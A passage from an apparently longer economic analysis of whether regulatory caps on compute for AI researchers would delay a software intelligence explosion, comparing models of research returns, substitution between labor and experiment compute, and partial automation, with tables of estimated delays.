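| Total | 24 | 84 | 60 |

In the 17-month example of full automation, a late cap lost most of its effect because most of the delay came from the early doublings. In this example, the last stage accounts for most of the delay, so a cap that began a year late would still add 53 of the 60 months. Regulators would lose little by waiting through the early stages, provided they could tell when those stages were ending.

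Partial automation also makes it harder for progress to speed itself up. If f is constant, the exponent on A in the growth rate is fλ − β, so progress accelerates only if f × r exceeds 1. At r = 1.39, the value in the 17-month example, AI would have to do more than 72% of research tasks. Below that share, progress accelerates only while f is rising.

### When the human tasks hold up the rest

The Cobb-Douglas form probably overstates what plentiful AI labor can achieve. It implies that if AI did half the research tasks, enough AI labor could raise research effort without limit, even if the people doing the other half never worked faster. In practice, a company gains little from a thousand well-written programs if nobody has time to decide which ones to run.

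In Tadepalli's model, the parameter σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. At σ = 1 the model is Cobb-Douglas, and at σ = 0 research requires every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE, and notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

People can do every task in this model, and AI can do only a fraction f of them. The company assigns people and AI labor to tasks so as to get the most research. If it has plenty of AI labor, it gives AI all the tasks that AI can do, and people concentrate on the others. Research effort is then:

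R = [f^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

X is AI labor, measured in human researchers, and H is the number of human researchers. When the fraction of tasks AI can do exceeds AI's share of the total workforce, X/(H + X), people also work on some of those tasks, until every task gets the same amount of labor. Research effort is then H + X.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks at the hypothetical company, which has 60 people and AI researchers who do the work of 200. AI makes up 77% of the workforce, so people leave the automated tasks to it, and research effort is 196. A tenfold cut in AI labor leaves AI doing the work of 20 people, a quarter of the workforce. People then go back to doing some of the automated tasks, and research effort falls to 80. If λ is 1, the cut slows research by a factor of 2.4.

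The result is very different if AI labor is abundant. Suppose better algorithms have made the company's chips 100 times as productive, so its AI researchers do the work of 20,000 people, and a cap cuts that to 2,000. The table compares the slowdown under Tadepalli's formula with the Cobb-Douglas one, again with λ = 1.

| Tasks AI can do | Research effort without a cap | Research effort with a cap | Slowdown | Slowdown in Cobb-Douglas |
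|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 106 | 105 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 342 | 303 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 2,670 | 1,230 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 14,600 | 2,040 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 20,060 | 2,060 | 9.7 | 10 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a company with 60 people can't raise its research effort above about 355, however much AI labor it has. Even with the cap, the company is close to that limit, so the cap reduces its research effort only slightly. Once AI can do 95% of tasks, the limit rises to about 130,000 and the amount of AI labor matters again. A cap could therefore seem harmless for years and then greatly restrict research as AI took over the last few tasks.

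METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. On work like this, a cap that removed the last few thousand dollars of agent time would sacrifice almost no progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit in the algorithms. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient would cut total compute by 45%, and further improvements could never bring the cut above 50%. Progress would come in a spurt, then stop until people improved the other step. A cap would delay the spurt but not change the total gain from it.

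### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli asks when this kind of research can speed itself up with a fixed number of chips and people. Better technology helps in two ways. It raises *efficiency*, the amount of research work each chip does on tasks AI can already do, and *capability*, the fraction of tasks AI can do at all. A 1% rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the fraction of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). Progress accelerates for good only if both of these conditions hold:

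- efficiency returns: λη / β > 1
- capability returns: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI researchers become more and more productive on their own tasks, but people cannot keep up with the rest. If only capability improves fast enough, the same amount of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Neither can make up for the other, so the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates. AI never takes over every task in this model, so an intelligence explosion can happen without full automation, though automation must spread fast enough.

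In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, in the wider economy, tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Chan, Winter and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

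Neither of Tadepalli's conditions depends on the number of chips, so a constant cap on the compute that runs AI researchers doesn't affect whether progress eventually accelerates. Its effect on the speed of progress depends on which of the two returns is lower. If efficiency returns are lower, research effort ends up proportional to AI labor, and the delay factor approaches (s₀/s₁)^λ, its value under full automation. If capability returns are lower, research effort ends up proportional to the number of people, and the cap's effect fades.

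Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns at 1.07 and capability returns at 3.45. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, so the cap would usually reach its full effect. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli presents this as a sign that an explosion is plausible, not as an estimate of its probability.

The capability estimate starts from METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 test tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

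Anthropic's figures suggest a slower pace. At Tadepalli's rate, the work that needs people would have shrunk by about two-thirds between March and August 2026, but by Anthropic's measure it shrank by a quarter, from 99% to 74%. Putting Anthropic's rate into Tadepalli's formula lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1, which is the threshold. Five months at one company is limited evidence, and Anthropic's staff may still be doing tasks that AI could handle. But the cap's effect could fade if capability is the slower of the two.

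Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should limit efficiency gains directly. At the central estimates, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved. A constant cap on the research share does not change efficiency returns.

### Three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modeling individual tasks. They multiply the elasticities of three steps in the feedback loop:

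return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises efficiency. It resembles r but covers all research inputs, including people and experiments. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

To quantify the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means that a gain of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by one point.

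Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each new point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, Claude Code. Early coding agents gave engineers no clear productivity gain, while Anthropic's engineers more recently estimated a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken about a ninefold gain.

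Both figures are very rough. The 15% depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year for the early stage of training at small scale to tenfold a year for all software. By their formula, tenfold progress would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. Progress of 2.5-fold, the estimate for the early stage of training at the largest scale, would raise the threshold to about 18%, and 1.5-fold would raise it to about 42%. Including the hundredfold growth in OpenAI's coding inference, which they left out, would also raise the threshold.

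The estimate of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability just as more compute does. But some algorithmic improvements help mainly in larger training runs. These would add less if compute stayed fixed, so the true threshold would be higher.

The 9% is more likely too high than too low as an average for the period. It rests on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and engineering is only part of research. Technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more as AI improves. Chan, Winter and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

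### What a cap does to the acceleration condition

A cap affects the condition by changing how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that this response equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to inference for AI researchers, and γ (gamma) converts better AI researchers into an equivalent number of extra ones. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a model one point better is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI researchers take a tenth of research spending, that improvement raises research effort by a tenth of that, or 1.5% to 3%.

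The formula is hard to reconcile with the 9%. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, a response of 9% would mean companies spent 30% to 60% of their research budgets on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues think this share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. To reach 15%, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on AI researchers at γ = 0.3 and slightly more than their entire budgets at γ = 0.15. Either the engineers overstated their gains or γ is too low. The estimate of γ comes from a 2023 study and combines results from different tasks and generations of models. Companies publish too little about their spending to settle the matter.

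The formula works only for a company that is free to divide its budget to get the most research. Such a company keeps buying each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of research. A binding cap on AI researchers stops the company before it reaches that point.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research, with $40 million for people, $40 million for experiments and $20 million for AI researchers. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a 1% increase in AI researchers raises research effort by 0.2%. If a cap then limits spending on AI researchers to $5 million and the company divides the other $15 million equally between people and experiments, research effort falls by about 13%. The share of spending on AI researchers falls from 20% to 5%, but a 1% increase in AI researchers would still raise research effort by 0.2%. The last dollar spent on them now adds nearly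 five times as much research effort as the last dollar spent on people or experiments.

An observer who applied the formula to the capped company with γ = 0.3 would calculate a response of 1.5% per point, when the true response is 6%, and would think the company was four times as far from self-sustaining acceleration as it really was. Under a binding cap, the spending share reflects the limit and doesn't even reveal what managers believe about the value of AI researchers.

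The true response can also depend on how well AI labor replaces people. The table shows the hypothetical company's AI labor falling from the equivalent of 200 researchers to 100, and leaves out experiments.

| How AI researchers and people combine | Gain in effort from 1% more AI labor, no cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable on every task | 0.77% | 0.63% |
| Cobb-Douglas, AI does half the tasks | 0.50% | 0.50% |
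| Tadepalli's formula, AI can do half the tasks | 0.32% | 0.42% |

If AI researchers and people are interchangeable, capping the share of AI labor used for AI research weakens the feedback loop, because AI does a smaller part of the work. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the cap doesn't change the loop's strength. If AI and human tasks bottleneck each other, the cap makes AI labor scarcer, so each improvement in the AI researchers adds proportionally more to research effort. The capped company then does less research but could be closer to the acceleration condition, which is about whether progress speeds up, not how fast it already is.

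A regulator therefore couldn't use a capped company's accounts to judge how close the company was to self-sustaining acceleration. Spending records from before the cap would help only until AI improved enough to change how the company would choose to spend. Cunningham and colleagues propose more direct evidence, such as a randomized trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. Such a trial would still work under a cap.

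## When experiments also need compute

Like the basic equation, Tadepalli's model of partial automation leaves out the compute that experiments need. As Tadepalli acknowledges, it therefore can't show whether a shortage of that compute would prevent an intelligence explosion.

If AI researchers are plentiful and chips for experiments are scarce, a cap could remove most of a company's AI researchers and slow its progress only a little. Losing the experiments would slow it far more. The size of the difference depends on how easily extra research labor can replace experiments, and the only direct estimates for AI companies contradict each other.

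### Labor, experiments and a ceiling

Tadepalli's σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, describes how research tasks combine. Here it describes how easily research labor and experiment compute replace each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of chips, a company that minimizes its costs uses about σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits research even if the other is plentiful.

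The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on the two inputs it is:

R = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labor, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, R = E^0.5 L^0.5. E and L both start at 1, which is today's level.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers the case where ρ = −0.2 and compute is fixed at 1. As labor grows, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and R approaches (½)^−5 = 32. In this case, software could never improve more than 32 times as fast as it does today, no matter how many AI researchers a company ran or how clever they were.

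The table uses this formula and assumes that λ = 1.

| Research labor | Research effort, ρ = −0.2 | Slowdown if labor falls to a tenth | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.3 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 1,000 |

A cap that cut AI labor from 1,000 to 100 would lower research effort from about 10.4 to 6.0. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the same cut would lower it from 31.6 to 10, and any tenfold cut in AI labor would slow research by the same factor of 3.2.

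When ρ is below zero, the delay from a given cut depends on how much AI labor the company had before the cut. If labor is abundant, a cap slows research only a little until it makes labor the scarce input. A constant cap therefore causes less delay as better algorithms make AI labor more abundant, though advancing automation has the opposite effect.

### Is the ceiling that low?

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. The last column of the table gives the slowdown when labor falls from 1,000 to 100.

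| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.01 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 1.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 1.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 3.2 |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

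Part of the argument is that the manufacturing figures may not apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because companies reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganize in days or weeks.

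Davidson also finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, because abundant labor could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the software. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

A second dispute is about which input is scarce. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the number of experiments grows along with labor. Skeptics can reply that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs are informative, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that the number of these large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply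 of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

Forethought interviewed researchers at AI companies in 2025, and they expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck even with 900 times as much cognitive labor. Their guesses implied a tenfold speed-up of software progress. The CES formula with ρ = −0.2 reproduces that speed-up, but so does a Cobb-Douglas formula in which AI researchers duplicate much of each other's work, so we can't use the guesses to choose between them. The two formulas imply somewhat different effects for a tenfold cut in AI labor, with progress slowing by a factor of 1.8 under CES and 2.2 under Cobb-Douglas.

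Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite these bottlenecks.

### Capping researchers or capping research

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and splits them evenly between AI researchers (N) and experiments (E). If research effort is R = N^0.5 E^0.5, then R is 50. A cap then limits AI researchers to 10 units. If the company moves the other 40 to experiments, effort falls 40%, to 30. If the 40 units leave research, for example to serve customers, effort falls 55%, to 22.

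| AI researchers' limit, in units | Loss of effort if freed compute goes to experiments | Loss of effort if it leaves research |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 11% |
| 30 | 8% | 23% |
| 20 | 20% | 37% |
| 10 | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 56% | 68% |

In the middle column, a mild cap barely slows research, because an even split is the best one in this formula and small departures from it do little harm. A rule limiting AI researchers would have to be strict to slow research much, unless it also stopped the company from expanding its experiments.

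Under a cap on all research compute, the company could not make up for having fewer AI researchers by running more experiments. If a law cut the total from 100 units to 20, the company would again divide the compute evenly between the two, and its research effort would fall to 10, a loss of 80%. It would have the same 10 units of AI researchers as under the narrower cap, but research would take three times as long.

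The gap widens when the inputs are hard to substitute for each other. The next table starts from abundant labor (L = 1,000, E = 1) and cuts each input to a tenth, again with λ = 1.

| What the cap cuts to a tenth | Slowdown, Cobb-Douglas | Slowdown, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Experiments | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The last row is the same in both columns because cutting both inputs to a CES formula by the same proportion always cuts research effort by that proportion. A regulator who caps everything, as AI Futures has proposed, can therefore predict the effect without knowing σ, but still needs to know λ. Predicting the effect of a cap on AI researchers alone requires both σ and λ.

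A fixed cap on AI researchers' share of research compute might also stop having an effect as each researcher needs less compute to run. With ρ = −0.2, the best share for AI researchers would fall from 50% to 24% after a thousandfold gain in their efficiency, and to 9% after a millionfold gain, when a 10% cap would no longer matter. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments. If both fell at the same rate, the best split would not change.

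The narrower cap is also harder to enforce. Many experiments, like data generation, consist of running models, so a company near its limit would have a reason to label as much of its work as possible "experiments".

### Opposite answers from one set of data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimize costs, σ is how strongly their compute per employee responds to the ratio of wages to compute prices.

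Their first version uses research compute as the second input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated σ is 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, estimated as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept paying for them, which suggests that labor can't replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

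The effect of a cap depends on which value is right. If σ is 2.58, cutting labor from 1,000 to 100 with experiments fixed slows research by a factor of 9.3, nearly as much as if experiments needed no compute. A company whose AI researchers had become ten times as efficient would want to give them 97% of its research compute, so even a generous cap would constrain it. If σ is zero, the same cut doesn't slow research, because research effort equals whichever input is scarcer.

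Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The ratio therefore depends on how OpenAI's accounts separated research from training, a distinction that Epoch AI considered too unclear to use. Because the ratio is constant, the number of large experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and they estimated many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

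The first version rests on somewhat better data. But if it were right, the estimate of σ shouldn't change when the size of training runs is added to the calculation, and it changes completely. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

The value of σ also decides whether software progress can speed itself up with chips held fixed. Whitfill and Wu derive three cases, given here in the notation of the basic equation:

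- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as in the basic equation.
- If σ equals 1, λ multiplied by labor's weight has to exceed β. With equal weights, the returns of 1.39 in the 17-month example shrink to about 0.70, and progress slows down.
- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

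A cap on AI researchers would thus have the most effect when an explosion is most likely. When σ is low, the cap does little, but experiment compute already limits the pace.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

The history of algorithms also offers evidence on how much research depends on compute. By an earlier estimate, the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

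Researchers first changed one component at a time in a small model and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the innovations they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. With published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total gain was still below 100-fold.

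Gundlach and colleagues propose as an explanation that the most important improvements help more as training runs get larger. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a low level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch to transformers. Measured in doublings, this switch and a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training text account for 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct.

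Much of this is extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and small errors in the measured trend would change the estimate of 352 considerably. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before models that reason at length were available.

If the pattern holds, scarce compute slows progress in two ways. A company needs a large training run to fully use an algorithm whose gains grow with scale, and it may not recognize the algorithm in small tests, where the gains look modest. A cap on AI researchers would still allow large tests, but a cap on all research compute could prevent them. Even without a cap, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips might run out of improvements that work at the available scale.

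Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. If this is right, the historical record overstates how much future progress needs compute.

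### AI systems that need fewer experiments

More direct evidence comes from testing whether AI systems can get the same result with less experimenting. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. They decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI system, the same for everyone, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

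The score is the compute that the best expert on a problem needed to reach some result, divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours and the model needed ten, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The scores of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months throughout.

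If the 2.3 counts as 2.3 times as much experiment compute, the maximum speed-up in the CES formula with ρ = −0.2 rises from 32 to 74, and research effort with labor of 1,000 rises from 10.4 to about 20. The conversion is rough, because the test used one chip running one experiment at a time, while companies run many experiments in parallel. But the result weakens the idea of a fixed ceiling. Because a cap on the number of AI researchers wouldn't lower their skill, a capped company could still have a few very good ones run its experiments.

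Extra thinking may also replace some experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 used its chip more efficiently as Jaffe and Sherburn let it generate more text between experiments. In the most intensive version, it had to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. This made it 1.38 times as efficient as its ordinary maximum setting (confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain) and raised the total cost by 53%. If the gain is real, a cap on AI labor would make each experiment somewhat less productive, because the AI researchers would have less time to plan it.

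A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows, so prediction can't yet replace most experiments. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

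The test probably overstates the ability of AI systems in some respects. Its problems have quick, reliable scores, which research at the leading companies often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts invented none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to show whether models can invent one.

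The test may understate AI models' abilities in other respects. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and a larger budget might have improved the model's results.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into two forecasting models and stress that the results are naive extrapolations. In a model from AI Futures, the share of simulations in which better research judgment alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This assumes that abilities the test doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast.

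The second calculation extends Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining progress, which is that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort by about 15%. They count only the gain from better AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add the gain from better-chosen experiments, which by their trend is equivalent to about 15% more experiment compute per point. If AI did all the research, progress would then sustain itself whenever γ, the value of a better AI researcher, exceeded about 0.21, as it does in most of Cunningham and colleagues' range. This holds for almost any division of spending between AI researchers and experiments, so a cap that only moved chips from one to the other would slow the company but probably not stop the acceleration.

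The result still depends on the share of research spending that goes to human researchers. If they took a third, only values in the upper half of the range for γ would be enough, and no value in the range would be enough once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

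## Estimates of research returns and what they do to a cap

Two parameters in the basic growth equation matter for a cap, and they are easily confused. The returns to research effort, r, determine whether fully automated AI research keeps speeding up or gradually slows, with or without a cap. The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much a given cut in the research share delays progress. Economists have estimated r for several kinds of software, and most of their ranges include 1, the threshold for acceleration. There is much less evidence on λ, and many modelers assume a value.

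### Returns as a ratio of growth rates

When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The rates are logarithmic, so a yearly doubling counts as 0.69 and a yearly tripling as 1.1.

Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 by assuming that effort and efficiency both triple each year, but r changes with the estimate of efficiency growth. The table divides each efficiency growth estimate they list by the same yearly tripling of effort.

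| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (early stage of training, small scale) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (early stage of training, largest scale) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (early stage of training, older estimate) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

Two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft.

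Tadepalli measures efficiency by the compute needed to run a model instead of the compute needed to train it. The main source is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, with models anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the compute needed fell about 3.2-fold a year. That estimate uses only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the figure to 2.5-fold. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The price data alone would give 1.36.

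In Tadepalli's simulations, the growth rate of efficiency matters more than all the other inputs combined. An intelligence explosion occurs in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

These two estimates of about 1 measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues count staff and chips as research effort, while Tadepalli counts only staff. If growing compute also contributed to past progress, Tadepalli's method attributes that contribution to staff.

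### Estimates for different kinds of software

Researchers can also estimate r from year-by-year records of effort and progress. Erdil and colleagues did this for five kinds of software in their 2024 survey. Ho and Whitfill did it in 2025 for three areas of AI, including language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. The table gives 90% intervals, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval from the published margin of error.

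| Kind of software | 2024 survey | 2025 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program (Stockfish) | 0.53 to 1.12 | |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1.28 to 6.90 | |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 0.25 to 3.10 | |

The best data are for chess, where the central estimate is 0.83. Erdil and colleagues warn that simply dividing the growth rates probably greatly overstates the returns for chess. They found statistically significant evidence that more effort brings faster progress in chess programs, but they call this evidence weak because they could not rule out reverse causation, in which developers put more effort into a program because it is already improving quickly.

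The central estimates from 2025 lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They include 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, the only area of AI whose whole interval is above 1. Ho and Whitfill then tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted compute at two-thirds and labor at one-third, because companies split their research budgets in about that ratio, and assumed that efficiency tripled each year. This gives an r of about 0.95, half the 1.89 they got by counting papers.

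A company in a software explosion would have a fixed number of chips, which lowers r further. Only labor would grow, and because its weight is one-third, research effort would grow only a third as fast as it would if chips grew at the same rate. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all the central values below 1. Whitfill and Wu derive the same correction for the case where labor and compute have fixed weights.

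### How Forethought reached 1.2

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4 for r. Forethought's second paper on the subject, by Davidson and Houlden, reaches a central value of 1.2 in five steps, starting from computer vision.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the gain in ability as well as in numbers | 2.8 |
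| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for training runs that no longer get larger | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy discoveries used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first step doubles r. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips, and Davidson and Houlden ask how many extra AI researchers that model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They settle on 2. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use for the value of a better model imply between 1 and 2, so Davidson and Houlden's value is at the top of that range.

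Training runs have grown quickly, and some past gains came from finding methods suited to each new size. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of ability, which leaves those gains out, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's method gave a doubling time of nine months. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by nine-sixteenths to adjust for those gains.

The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, about ten orders of magnitude away. Three orders of magnitude of progress before full automation would then lower r from 1.7 to 1.2.

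The greatest disagreement is about experiments. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter when compute stops growing. They argue that extra compute never increased the number of the most useful experiments, which are about as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs grew too. But their equation gives labor and experiments equal weight, so if the number of useful experiments had grown as fast as research staff, they would have to halve r.

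| Reduction in r for fixed experiment compute | Final r after the remaining steps |
|---|---|
| One quarter (Forethought's choice) | 1.2 |
| One half (equal weights) | 0.8 |
| Two-thirds (weights from spending) | 0.5 |

Interviews support a smaller reduction. AI researchers told the AI 2027 group that with a tenth of their compute they would make progress about 40% more slowly. That corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on compute, close to Forethought's quarter and far from two-thirds. The researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced, and the estimates based on spending shares assume that companies divide their budgets well.

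Davidson and Houlden also estimated the value counting only the compute saved in running AI researchers, ignoring gains in ability, and got between 1 and 2.

### Values of λ

λ would be easy to measure if companies occasionally doubled their research staff overnight. But steady growth reveals only the ratio r.

Modelers have therefore chosen very different values. Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's three central values. Ryan Greenblatt uses 0.7, from Davidson's takeoff model. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, which falls to 0.3 when a cap reduces the number of AI researchers but doesn't affect experiments. The table covers this range.

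| Exponent | Delay factor, share cut to one half | Delay factor, share cut to one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
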